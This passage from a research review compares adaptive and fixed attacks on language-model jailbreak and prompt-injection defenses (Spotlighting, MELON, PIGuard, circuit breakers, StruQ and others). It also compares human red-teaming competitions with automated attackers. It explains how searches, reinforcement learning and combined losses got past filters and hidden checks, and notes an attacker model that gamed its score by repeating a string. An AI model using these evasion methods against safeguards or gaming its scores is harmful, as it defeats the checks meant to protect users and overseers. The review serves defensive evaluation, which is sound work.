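Most of the improved settings and objectives were not tailored to any one defense. An early attempt to tailor an attack targeted R2D2, the model that Mazeika and colleagues had trained against GCG. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) combined a human-written prompt template, which has a slot for the harmful request, with a random search. The search makes random changes to a suffix and keeps those that make the model more likely to begin its reply with an agreeable word. It needs the model's probabilities but no gradients, and its objective is much the same as GCG's.

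With the team's standard template, random search succeeded on 12% of requests against R2D2. The researchers found that R2D2 was unusually sensitive to one style of prompt, so they wrote a new template in that style. It worked on 90% of requests without search and on 100% with it. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from a person noticing R2D2's sensitivity to that style. Mazeika and colleagues used different requests and a different judge, so their earlier figures are not directly comparable, but the rise from 12% to 100% doesn't depend on those figures.

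Andriushchenko and colleagues also reached 100% attack success on about a dozen other models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama, with GPT-4 as the judge. They adapted the template to only some of these models. The R2D2 result is the most useful here because R2D2 was the only model in the group trained against a specific automated attack.

### One loop, three automated attacks

Nasr and colleagues did the same kind of work on a larger scale, against 12 published defenses. They released a preprint in October 2025, which is the source of the results below, and the paper appeared at USENIX Security, a leading security conference, in 2026. They don't present their attacks as new. Their argument is that existing ideas are enough if someone applies them carefully, and they describe all of these ideas as one loop:

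1. Propose some candidate prompts.
2. Score each one by how close it comes to the attacker's goal.
3. Select the most promising.
4. Update whatever produces the candidates, then go back to the first step.

GCG and human attackers both fit this description. The team ran the loop in three automated forms and held a public competition for human red-teamers.

For the gradient attack, the team implemented GCG as in the original 2023 paper and used it against only one defense. They think gradient attacks on language models are still unreliable and generally recommend attacks that work directly with readable text.

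In the reinforcement-learning form, one language model is trained to attack another. The attacker proposes a prompt, receives the defended system's response and a score, reflects on both, and tries again. The team ran 32 independent sessions of five rounds for each test sample, or 160 attempts, and the best score in each session counts. Between sessions, the training method GRPO adjusts the attacker's weights to make approaches that scored above the group's average more likely. The attacker was a closed model without safety training, so other researchers can't easily repeat these experiments.

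This attack was adaptive because the attacker model received the methodology section of the paper that introduced the defense. The scoring rule also varied, although only Data Sentinel had its own. That defense checks whether a detector model can still repeat a secret key, so a good prompt had to make the attacker's desired output likely in the main model and the secret key likely in the detector. The score combined the perplexity (a measure of how improbable a model finds a piece of text) of the desired output with that of the key, which had a weight of 1.5.

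The third form was an evolutionary search. A program kept a pool of earlier attempts, sorted by length and diversity so that one successful style wouldn't dominate. It showed some of them to Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's strongest model at the time, which wrote eight new candidates. Another model scored each result from 1 to 10 and added comments, because knowing only that an attempt had failed would give the search nothing to improve on. Each scenario was limited to 800 queries, or 100 rounds of eight. The team tried two versions of the evolutionary algorithm, found that the choice mattered little, and did not tune the settings.

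This search used the same procedure against most defenses, so under the definitions used here it is closer to a strong default attack than to an adaptive one, although the paper's title calls all of the attacks adaptive. Against the filters, the team also gave the search the detector's confidence score, and in one experiment they gave it a full description of the defense.

### Prompting and training defenses

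Two of the three prompting defenses try to stop prompt injection. Spotlighting marks the trusted text with special tokens and tells the model to pay attention to it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request. Nasr and colleagues tested both on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent uses tools such as email and calendars, and the data contains planted instructions. They report attack success rates as low as 1% for the benchmark's fixed attacks and above 95% for their search.

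The 1% comes from using Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a model that another team had already trained to ignore injections. But on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attack succeeded 28% of the time with Spotlighting and 30% without it. The results from this weak attack were enough to show that Spotlighting did almost nothing on that model, even without an adaptive attack.

The third prompting defense, RPO, is meant for jailbreaks. Its developers used gradients to optimize a piece of text against existing attacks, so that adding it to a prompt makes the model refuse. On HarmBench, the reinforcement-learning attack got past RPO 98% of the time and GCG 96%. The team attacking RPO ran GCG as originally published, so a default attack was enough here, and the far more elaborate reinforcement-learning attack added only two percentage points.

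Of the three training defenses, circuit breakers fell furthest short of their reputation. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded against them on 100% of HarmBench behaviors. The attack's score combined the perplexity of a harmful target text, as in token forcing, with the output of HarmBench's own classifier.

StruQ trains a model to keep instructions and data apart. Nasr and colleagues tested whether an attacker who controls the data could make the model output a fixed phrase, and their reinforcement-learning attack succeeded in every case. At one stage the attacker model had learned to earn high scores by repeating a string, which worked because models tend to echo repeated text. The team regarded this as cheating on the score, not as evidence about StruQ, and checked all of their attacks by hand for similar cheating.

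The MetaSecAlign paper reported a 2% success rate for fixed attacks on AgentDojo, but the search reached 96%. *Claudini* also broke the model using its weights, whereas the search used only what the system returned. MetaSecAlign's training did make the attacker's work harder. The search typically needed 37 queries to find its first success, which is still very few, compared with 14 against ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, the model that MetaSecAlign is built on.

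### Filters and hidden checks

Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small classifiers that their developers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. The fourth filter, Model Armor, is a commercial product from Google. The table gives AgentDojo results, in percent, for the defenses that the team placed around other models. The attacks covered 80 scenarios, and the second column shows the share of ordinary tasks the agent could still complete when it was not under attack.

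| Defense | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 30 | 100 | 75 |
| Spotlighting | 75 | 28 | 99 | 47 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73 | 21 | 95 | 69 |
| Protect AI | 39 | 15 | 90 | 81 |
| PIGuard | 39 | 0 | 71 | 49 |
| PromptGuard | 72 | 26 | 94 | 75 |
| Model Armor | 59 | 28 | 90 | 56 |
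| MELON | 58 | 0 | 89 | 71 |

The first row matters most for interpreting the others because it has no defense. Moving from the fixed attack to the search still raised the success rate on Gemini from 30% to 100%. That 70-point rise comes from using a much better attack, not from adapting to a defense. The same effect probably explains most of the rise against PromptGuard, from 26% to 94%.

PIGuard was the most resistant filter, at 71%. But with PIGuard in place, Gemini completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%. A filter that blocks a lot of legitimate data will also block some attacks, and Nasr and colleagues doubt that the apparent robustness would survive if someone adjusted the filters to a tolerable rate of false alarms. That can't be the whole explanation, since Protect AI's detector cost just as many ordinary tasks and still let 90% of the attacks through. (The team excluded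 some scenarios for that detector because it mistook the data to be stolen for an attack and removed it.)

The last two defenses rely on hidden checks. To beat Data Sentinel, an attacker has to get past the detector and also make the main model do a different task, such as sorting spam instead of classifying a message's sentiment. The reinforcement-learning attack did both every time, and the model then performed the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defense. Early in training, Data Sentinel stopped nearly all of the attacker model's prompts. The attacker model then found a few that partly worked and improved quickly from there. Stopping the attack after the first few rounds would have made the defense look strong.

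### What knowing about MELON was worth

MELON, the other hidden check, runs the model a second time with a different request and looks for tool calls that appear in both runs. It is the only defense for which Nasr and colleagues ran the same search with and without knowledge of how the defense works. All of the following success rates are for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Attack | No defense | MELON |
|---|---|---|
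| Fixed attack | 35% | 23% |
| Search, no knowledge of MELON | 100% | 76% |
| Search, full knowledge of MELON | does not apply | 95% |

Without any information about MELON, the search gained 53 points over the fixed attack, and full information added another 19. Some of the prompts it found without that information happened to trigger the forbidden tool call only in the real run. Given the paper and implementation details, the search quickly began to produce prompts designed to make the two runs behave differently.

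This is the paper's best-controlled evidence on how much knowing the defense helps an attacker, because the target, the scenarios and the search stayed the same, but it is only one comparison. The 19-point difference is about 15 of the 80 scenarios, and the team notes that results vary a lot between runs of the search. The uninformed search also scored high enough that knowing the defense could add at most 24 points. MELON depends on a secret more than most defenses do, so knowing how it works probably helps an attacker more than it would against an ordinary filter.

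The 53 points are also relevant to the comparison between people and algorithms. The uninformed search obtained most of the gain even though, like the red-teamers in the study by Li and colleagues, it could only try attacks and observe the responses.

### GPT-5 Mini held out better than most add-ons

The search did noticeably worse against GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model. The fixed attack never succeeded against that model, with or without a defense, so even a useless filter would have appeared perfectly robust when tested with it.

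The search succeeded 75% of the time against GPT-5 Mini with no defense, and between 47% and 81% of the time with a defense added. It typically needed 58 queries for its first success against GPT-5 Mini, compared with 13 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. So GPT-5 Mini on its own was about as hard to attack as Gemini with PIGuard, and it still completed 72% of its ordinary tasks. OpenAI's training appears to have protected GPT-5 Mini more than most of the add-on defenses protected Gemini.

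Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget, such as several independent searches per scenario, would also produce a high success rate against GPT-5 Mini. That's plausible given how much the runs vary, but they didn't test it. Longer searches might not help much, because most of theirs stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

Jain and colleagues also found that models with similarly low average attack success rates could differ greatly on individual scenarios. Their attackers, which could change approach over 15 rounds, succeeded 8.3% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.1% against GPT-5.4. On one scenario, however, they succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% against GPT-5.4.

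### Only two of the twelve were jailbreak tests

Nasr and colleagues tested only two defenses against jailbreaks, RPO and circuit breakers, and adaptive attacks succeeded against them 98% and 100% of the time. The other ten tests all concerned prompt injection. People often cite the paper as showing that jailbreak defenses fail against adaptive attacks, but it has no results for jailbreak filters, which many companies rely on.

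Prompt injections and jailbreaks are hard to defend against for different reasons. In a typical AgentDojo attack, the planted text asks the agent to send an email or invite someone to a channel. The agent is supposed to do these things when its user asks, so its training to refuse harmful requests offers little protection, and the defense has to work out who is asking. In a jailbreak test, the request itself is harmful, which both the model and any filter can use to recognize it. We therefore can't infer from a 90% attack success rate against an injection filter how well a similar attack would do against a filter that looks for instructions on making weapons.

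Success is easier to check for prompt injection than for jailbreaks, because researchers can see whether the agent sent the email. The two jailbreak results depend more on the judge, and the attacker model learned to satisfy, among other things, the same HarmBench classifier that helped score its attempts. The team's manual check is the main protection against inflated jailbreak numbers.

### Attack strings made for one defense

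Several months earlier, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) broke eight injection defenses in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They used 100 test cases and two small agents, one based on Vicuna 7B and one on Llama 3 8B. Every adaptive attack succeeded more than half the time.

Reaching this threshold is less impressive for the Vicuna agent, because planted instructions with no optimization already succeeded 56% of the time when the agent had no defense. The defenses reduced the success rate to as little as 12%, and the adaptive attacks raised it again. The Llama agent is the better test, because plain instructions succeeded only 9% of the time even without a defense.

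All of the attacks added an optimized string to the planted instruction, and Zhan and colleagues changed the optimization to suit each type of defense. Against detectors, they combined two losses:

L = α · L(attack) + (1 − α) · L(detect)

The first term is the token-forcing loss, whose target is the opening of the desired tool call. The second is low when the detector classifies the text as harmless, and α sets the balance between them. One of the detectors was a classifier from Protect AI, whose filter Nasr and colleagues later attacked. It caught 61% of the plain injections but only 1% of the optimized ones on the Vicuna agent and 10% on the Llama agent.

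Two of the defenses are aimed at optimized strings in particular. A perplexity filter rejects text that a language model finds improbable, which includes most of the gibberish that GCG produces. Paraphrasing rewrites the incoming data, so the exact tokens of the attack are lost. For these two, the team compared strings that GCG had optimized against the undefended agent with strings made for the defense:

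| Defense | Agent | String made for the undefended agent | String made for this defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Vicuna 7B | 24% | 76% |
| Perplexity filter | Llama 3 8B | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing | Vicuna 7B | 53% | 79% |
| Paraphrasing | Llama 3 8B | 8% | 54% |

Both columns come from optimized attacks with full access to the agent's weights, so the gain of 26 to 52 points is a much better estimate of the effect of adaptation than a comparison between a fixed template and a powerful search would give. The estimate is imperfect, though, because the attack on paraphrasing optimizes two strings where the standard attack optimizes one, and the attack on the perplexity filter uses a different algorithm that produces more readable text. One would also expect adaptation to help most against defenses designed to stop GCG strings.

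The team then tried each string against the defenses it was not made for. The string made for a defense was usually the most effective against it, by a large margin for the strongest defenses. This supports the rule that an attack that defeated one defense isn't an adaptive attack on another.

The attacker in these experiments knew the agent's weights, the defense and the user's request, which someone planting text on a web page normally wouldn't know. The objective also had a familiar problem, because the strings controlled only the agent's first action and stealing data required two actions. On the Vicuna agent, the first step of a theft succeeded 90% of the time and the second 75%, averaged over the defenses.

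### Measuring the gap in 2026

By 2026, researchers had begun to report success rates for fixed and adaptive attacks side by side. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, tested injection defenses of all four kinds on Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. The most successful fixed attack against each defense succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the most successful adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

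These two averages come from different sets of test cases. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on only 40, because running them on all 420 would have cost too much. The team chose the 40 from cases in which a fixed attack had already worked on the undefended model. The fixed attacks would presumably have done better on those 40 than on the full 420, so part of the 20-point gap probably comes from the selection.

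On the other hand, 41.8% is far below what Nasr and colleagues achieved, even though one of the six adaptive attacks was an evolutionary search with their default settings. Weaker attackers may be one reason. In TAP, another of the six, a modified 4-billion-parameter model wrote the prompts, while Nasr and colleagues had used Gemini 2.5 Pro. If attacker strength explains the difference, the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks depends on the attacker's model and will grow as better models become available.

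He and colleagues also propose a defense, RETA, which trains the agent to check whether each action follows from the user's request. None of the six adaptive attacks succeeded against it in more than four of the 40 cases (10%), a very good result compared with the other defenses. But RETA's developers chose the attacks themselves, as the developers of the earlier defenses did.

For jailbreaks, the most relevant numbers are in *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026), which tested several defenses on HarmBench with DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open model. One attack was a fixed set of prompts that methods such as GCG, PAIR and TAP had produced earlier. The other two, X-Teaming and AutoDAN-Turbo, query the defended model and revise their prompts in response. The paper's own defense, SED, turns each harmful failure it detects into a written rule for later conversations.

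| Defense | Fixed attack set | X-Teaming | AutoDAN-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6% | 50.0% | 98.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8.2% | 39.9% | 97.9% |
| SafeHarbor | 9.6% | 35.2% | 93.4% |
| SED | 3.1% | 7.8% | 17.8% |

The attack success rate against Llama Guard 3, a filter from Meta, rose from 8.2% with the fixed set to 97.9% with AutoDAN-Turbo. The rate for the undefended model also rose, from 25.6% to 98.0%, because AutoDAN-Turbo is a much stronger attack. A fairer measure of the filter's contribution is the share of successful attacks it removes, which was 68% for the fixed set, 20% for X-Teaming and practically zero for AutoDAN-Turbo. The attacker's ability to react to the defense could explain this decline. Some of it may also come from AutoDAN-Turbo's prompts being of a kind that the filter doesn't recognize, which could have happened with a fixed list of them as well.

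Le and colleagues call both attacks adaptive, but under the stricter definition they are default attacks that learn from feedback, because nobody adapted either method to Llama Guard 3. A person who studied the filter might do even better against SafeHarbor or SED.

The choice of model again made a large difference. Without any defense, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded 98.0% of the time on DeepSeek V4 Flash, 30.3% on GLM-5.2 and 19.4% on Kimi K3, two other open Chinese models. X-Teaming succeeded more often on Kimi K3 than on GLM-5.2, so which of those two models looks safer depends on the attack.

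Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, placed misleading pop-ups on copies of real websites and measured how often an agent carried out the attacker's final goal, such as downloading a file. The adaptive attacker had a description of the defense and up to ten queries per page. For agents that read both the screen and the page's code, adapting the attack raised the average success rate across 11 defenses from about 81% to 92%. One defense accounted for most of the increase. Most of the 11 had already failed against the fixed pop-ups, so their rates could not rise much.

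The exception was SnapGuard, which looks for signs of injection in screenshots. The attack success rate against it rose from 15.9% to 80.6%. Nearly all of its alarms on the fixed pages came from a check of image complexity, which plain borders in the screenshots happened to trigger. The low initial rate was therefore largely due to the page design, and an attacker who could change the background could easily get around the check.

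After the search chose its best page, the team ran that page three more times and counted only the new runs. This kept a lucky success during the search from exaggerating the result, which is a common problem.

Zhang and colleagues also retrained one of the detectors on their attack pages. The fixed attack's success rate fell from 87.0% to zero, but the retrained detector flagged 76.7% of harmless pop-ups, up from 1.1%. As with PIGuard, the attack's success rate alone would have made the defense look much better than it was.

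### Circuit breakers under different attacks

Few defenses have been tested against as many different attacks as circuit breakers, so they are the best case for comparing attack methods. All rows except the last are for the version built on Llama 3 8B.

| Attack | Tested by | ASR | Attacker's access | Judge | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, default | Li and colleagues | 2.9% | Weights | GPT-4o, then a person | 240 HarmBench behaviors |
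| Six default attacks, pooled | Li and colleagues | 8.3% | Weights for two of the six | GPT-4o, then a person | The same 240 |
| Human red-teamers | Li and colleagues | 51.7% | Chat only | Two people, then GPT-4o | The same 240 |
| Embedding attack with repaired settings | Schwinn and Geisler | 100% | Weights, and inputs that match no text | Automated, best of 20 responses | HarmBench |
| GCG with the REINFORCE objective | Geisler and colleagues | 23% | Weights | Automated, also guided the search | HarmBench's plain requests |
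| The same with selected openings | Geisler and colleagues | 48% | Weights | Automated, also guided the search | HarmBench's plain requests |
| Reinforcement learning | Nasr and colleagues | 100% | Text, probabilities and the defense's methodology | Automated, then checked by hand | HarmBench |

None of these teams tuned GCG's settings for circuit breakers while keeping its objective the same, so their results don't isolate the effect of ordinary tuning on this defense. The repaired embedding attack is the nearest substitute, but it can't be carried out by typing a prompt.

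The effect of the objective is easier to see because Geisler and colleagues also tested standard GCG on the same behaviors with the same judge, and it succeeded 2% of the time.

The reinforcement-learning attack reached 100% with readable prompts, so the default attacks did not fail because they were automated. Its objective differed from default GCG's, and it also used a language model to write its prompts, had a description of the defense and trained on the results of earlier attempts. Nobody removed these differences one at a time, so it's hard to tell which ones mattered. The attack also had 160 attempts per behavior and could see probabilities, while the red-teamers had a chat window and at most 90 minutes. It beat them by 48 points, but that comparison is at least as unequal as the one in which people beat GCG by 49 points.

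## Do humans still do better when the automated attack adapts?

In the public competition held by Nasr and colleagues, people attacked some of the same defended systems as the team's evolutionary search did. This allows a more direct comparison of human and automated attacks than the separate studies of circuit breakers.

More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. The competition had 40 challenges, each based on a scenario from the agent benchmark AgentDojo. Participants saw the user's request and the action they had to trigger. They wrote an attack, and the platform inserted it into the data the agent would read. They could then watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls live, see whether the attack had worked, and try again.

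### People with less information than the algorithm

The competition partly reversed the imbalance in the study by Li and colleagues, where the people knew more about each defense than the algorithms did. The organizers hid the models' names behind pseudonyms and did not tell participants that a defense might be present. The search, however, received the confidence scores of the filters it was attacking. It probably also had a full description of MELON, because the team's overall results use the success rate of the fully informed version. Against the other defenses, the search knew about as little as the participants did.

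The scoring rules also made the task harder for people. A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens the participant had used, and the shortest successful attack on each challenge won $200, so participants had a reason to look for short attacks instead of reliable ones. To score, they also had to get the agent to complete both the user's original request and the planted task, while the search only had to get the planted task done. The team dropped this condition when counting successful attacks for its main results, but participants had still been trying to meet it.

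### The 29 shared scenarios

The competition and the search overlapped on 29 scenarios, each a combination of a task, a model and in most cases a defense. Collectively, the participants succeeded on all 29. The search succeeded on 20 (69%), with up to 800 queries each. That success rate is lower than most of its others, probably because the shared scenarios include GPT-5 and the unusually resistant GPT-5 Mini.

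Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Depending on which participants we count, people beat the search by 31 percentage points, beat it by six, or lose to it.

The 100% figure favors the humans because one success per scenario was enough, and several hundred people may have tried a given scenario. Each person started separately with their own ideas, so if one got stuck on a bad approach, another could still find a good one. The automated search had only one run per scenario, with no restarts, even though its results vary a lot between runs.

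Pooling also affects their finding that people needed fewer queries, with the best participant using as few as 50. The query limits in this comparison seem to apply to each participant separately. If 300 people each make 50 queries, they make 15,000 attempts in total, while the search could make at most 800.

*AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how much repetition can add. In it, language models attempted 70 AI security challenges ten times each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 46.9% of its individual runs but solved 61% of the challenges at least once. Pooling attempts probably helps people more, because hundreds of people differ from each other much more than ten runs of one model do.

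Averaging over participants has the opposite problem. Anyone could enter the competition, and Nasr and colleagues note that most of the attacks may have come from inexperienced people or from people who submitted the same thing repeatedly. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern on Crucible, a public website for practicing attacks on AI systems, where 41.1% of users never solved a challenge. The median user made 18 attempts, and the most active made 37,698. An average over such a group mostly reflects how many casual visitors it includes, and an algorithm that uses all 800 queries will easily beat it.

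The fairest available comparison is probably one person against one run of the search, and the result is close to a tie. This comparison still slightly favors the humans, because the 75% is the best score among three people, while the search got only one run. But participants put more effort into some scenarios than others, which probably lowered their scores. With 29 scenarios and three people, a difference of two scenarios could easily be luck.

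### Why a defended system can look weaker than an undefended one

For each of five defenses, the organizers chose one task and ran it with and without the defense on six model configurations. The table shows the human results as the percentage of submissions that succeeded, whereas the attack success rate used for the search is the share of scenarios it broke.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Flash without the defense | Gemini 2.5 Flash with the defense | Configurations with a higher rate when defended |
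|---|---|---|---|
| MELON | 2.7 | 0.3 | 1 of 6 |
| PromptGuard | 9.3 | 23.8 | 5 of 6 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 4.4 | 3.0 | 3 of 6 |
| Spotlighting | 28.8 | 43.7 | 4 of 6 |
| Protect AI | 2.9 | 4.8 | 4 of 6 |

In 17 of the 30 pairs, the defended system had the higher rate. Taken literally, PromptGuard would make Gemini 2.5 Flash more than twice as easy to attack. But PromptGuard is a filter, and all it can do is block text before the model acts on it. Apart from chance, an attack that works with the filter in place would also work without it. The increase must therefore come from differences in what people submitted, not from the filter. (This argument is weaker for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, which change the text the model reads and could conceivably confuse it.)

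Nasr and colleagues don't explain the increases, which have several plausible causes. The defended and undefended challenges used the same task, so participants could reuse an attack that had worked on one against the other. Casual participants may have tried only one of the challenges. Participants who had already succeeded also kept submitting shorter variants to improve their score. Many of these extra submissions presumably failed, and their number could differ between the two challenges.

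A made-up example shows how large such effects can be. Suppose experts make 100 submissions against an undefended system and half of them work, while beginners make 1,000 and 1% work. Together they succeed 60 times in 1,100 submissions, or 5.5%. Now suppose a defense halves everyone's chances, but most of the beginners skip the defended version, so beginners make only 200 submissions. The experts' 100 submissions now produce 25 successes and the beginners' 200 produce one. That is 26 out of 300, so the overall success rate rises to 8.7% even though the defense made every attacker less successful.

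A per-submission rate is more informative when it changes a lot and in the same direction across models. With MELON, it fell in five of six configurations, including a drop from 11.1% to 0.4% on Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning. Different participants could explain part of that drop, but it is large enough to suggest that MELON made a typical attack much less likely to work. People still got past MELON 69 times in total. An attacker who can keep trying will get through eventually, but the lower rate might help a provider that notices failed attacks and closes accounts.

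The published numbers also conflict, without explanation. Nasr and colleagues write that participants defeated every challenge, yet their tables show an attack success rate of 0.0% for MELON on Gemini 2.5 Pro and for GPT-5 at two settings, both with and without Protect AI's filter. Rounding would explain this only if fewer than one submission in 2,000 succeeded. The tables may instead count only attacks that also completed the user's request. So the reported 100% may depend on a few rare successes or on how the team defined success.

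### A much larger human competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition run by Gray Swan AI, the company behind CYGNET. The competition had no automated attacker to compare people with, but it is large enough to show how human success depends on the way it is counted. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. An attack succeeded only if it made an agent do something harmful and left no sign of it in the reply to the user.

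Participants could try an attack first and submit it to the judges only if the result looked promising. The 8,648 successful attacks were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of those submitted. The paper calculates success rates over all attempts, and they range from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But people broke Opus on 13 of 37 scenarios (35%) and Gemini on all 37. An automated search that broke Opus on 35% of scenarios could have done no better than these people, even though its rate would look 70 times higher than their 0.5% per attempt.

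The organizers took more care than most to make the models comparable. They hid the models' names, randomized the default choice, and found that most models had between 130 and 160 different attackers. A difference as large as 0.5% versus 8.5% therefore probably reflects the models. Dziemian and colleagues still warn against treating the rates as a measure of real-world security, partly because participants knew the whole conversation and the exact action to trigger, which an outsider usually would not.

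A few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results. One participant wrote the largest family of near-identical attacks, 63 in all, which worked on 21 scenarios and nine models. What humans can do is hard to say from these results because they depend so much on whether someone like that happens to enter.

### Scripts against manual attacks

Automation appears to outperform manual work in the Crucible data. Mulla and colleagues looked at 30 challenges, many of which ask players to trick a chatbot into revealing a secret string. People who used automation at some point on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for people who worked on it entirely by hand.

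A person chose and set up each automated approach, so this comparison isn't really between humans and algorithms. Users also decided for themselves whether to automate. Someone willing to write a program for a puzzle is probably more skilled and persistent than the average visitor, and would likely have done better by hand too. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8.0 for manual ones, partly because the researchers labeled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and sessions with ten or fewer as manual.

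More than half of the automated group had used both methods on the same challenge. If a person failed by hand and then succeeded with a script, the attempt counted as a success for automation but not as a failure for manual work. However, the mixed cases succeeded only 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for the purely automated ones, so leaving them out would widen the gap between the automated and manual success rates. The comparison is probably also biased against automation, because people mostly write scripts for challenges that are too hard to solve by hand.

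Manual solutions were faster, with a median of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 for automated ones. But people have little reason to write a program for a challenge they can solve by hand in two minutes, so these medians are weak evidence of which method is quicker on the same problem. The times also include any breaks taken between the first submission and the successful one.

*AIRTBench*, which uses challenges from the same website, removes the person from the automated side. Dawson and colleagues gave each model the description and starter code that human players receive, and the model had to write and run its own attacks. The best one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 43 of the 70 challenges. Dawson and colleagues report that models needed minutes where people typically needed hours or days, and that they were more than 5,000 times as efficient on hard challenges. The models were clearly fast,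 but if the human times include breaks such as nights and weekends, as they do in the study by Mulla and colleagues, the factor of 5,000 is a poor measure of how much work the challenges took people.

These models date from early 2025. They averaged 49% on prompt injection, but even the best stayed below 26% on challenges that required breaking into the surrounding system.

### Automated attackers from AI labs in 2026

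The newest comparisons favor automated attacks by much wider margins. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models while those models learned to resist it. According to The Decoder, GPT-Red found successful attacks in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

The data company Appen points out that these numbers come from one prompt-injection arena with predefined scenarios and are not a general ranking, so they don't show that GPT-Red is six times as good as people at attacking. The human score of 13% is also far below the 100% that the participants in the competition by Nasr and colleagues achieved together. The targets were different, but a human score also depends on how many people took part, how long they had and whether their successes were pooled. Still, GPT-Red's 71-point lead is hard to explain by the method of counting alone,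 unless the human testing was very brief.

OpenAI built GPT-Red mainly for one kind of attack and trained it less on conversations with several turns, on images and on jailbreaks that violate content rules. Li and colleagues' red-teamers succeeded with jailbreaks, usually over several turns, so the GPT-Red result doesn't show that the model would have matched them.

Some results from Anvil, Anthropic's automated red-teaming system, are closer to that study because they concern jailbreaks of safety classifiers. In biosecurity tests, Anvil found more severe jailbreaks than human testers in 23 of 24 combinations and tied in the other. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) reports that this took at most 48 hours. According to *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, people in one bug bounty for a biosecurity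 classifier spent a total of 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a high-severity jailbreak for only one of eight test questions, plus weaker ones for three others.

More people or restarts can't easily explain this result, since the humans had plenty of time. The result is better evidence against a general human advantage than GPT-Red's 84% is. It is unclear how much Anvil gained from its developers' knowledge of how such classifiers work, which outside testers may not have had.

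Another Anvil test counted the requests needed to find the first substantial leak of a model's reasoning. Anvil needed 435 and human experts needed about 102,200, according to 智东西. At one request per minute, 102,200 requests would take about 1,700 hours, so the experts probably used scripts for many of them. If so, the test compared an AI agent with people using software, and the number of requests is a poor measure of the time or money each side spent.

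UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, also reports an automated attack that succeeded against safeguards for which human red-teamers had found only one fully successful attack in more than 3,700 hours.

### A human advantage or a bigger crowd?

Nasr and colleagues conclude from their competition that attacks from human experts remain valuable and that developers can't yet rely entirely on automated methods to find every weakness. That follows from their data, because the crowd broke nine scenarios that the search did not. But the data don't show that a person is a better attacker than an algorithm, because the crowd had hundreds of independent starts and the search had one. The three people who can be compared with the search individually finished both above and below it.

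On the other hand, individual participants did about as well as the search even though they knew less about the filters, had to keep their attacks short and aimed for a stricter definition of success. With a description of each defense, the best of them might have done noticeably better. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers this kind of information. But running the search several times would probably have raised its score too. Nobody tested either change, so we can't tell from the competition whether the participants or the search would do better if both changes were made.

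There is better evidence that people are good at inventing new types of attack. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* notes that some strategies discovered by people work on many models but don't emerge naturally from automated methods. Nasr and colleagues likewise noticed no completely new strategy among the successful attacks from their search, which were mostly variations on ideas already in the literature or on the internet. Any given strategy may not give people an advantage for long, because once they publish it, a language model can learn it and apply it thousands of times. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends* also cites work in which the most capable language models already performed about as well as experienced red-teamers.

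Unequal numbers and restarts seem to explain most of the 31-point gap in the 2025 competition. The search also relied on Gemini 2.5 Pro to write its attacks, and attackers built on 2026 models have since outperformed human testers by margins that are hard to explain away. Humans now seem unlikely to have a general advantage over adaptive algorithms, at least for prompt injection and for the classifiers that Anvil attacked. A human advantage is more plausible in long conversations and in inventing new strategies, where the automated systems have had less training or shown less originality.

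Companies are still paying people to look for attacks. Gray Swan relaunched its public contest in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes, as Kahn reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026). Even if an automated attacker has a higher success rate, people may find attacks it misses.

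## How can human and automated effort be made comparable?

In the competition run by Nasr and colleagues, whether people beat the automated search depends on which people are counted and how. A fairer comparison would need effort parity, meaning that the attackers get equivalent budgets, tuning and knowledge of the defense. Equal knowledge is fairly easy to arrange, since the organizers can give everyone the paper that introduced the defense. Equal budgets are harder because people and algorithms use different resources.

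### Queries, hours and money

Queries to the target are easy to count, but a query limit favors people, who do most of their work between messages. A default GCG run evaluates 256,000 candidates for one behavior. A person trying one candidate per minute would need more than 500 eight-hour days to test that many. A limit of 500 queries would hardly restrict that person, but it would stop GCG before the end of its first step.

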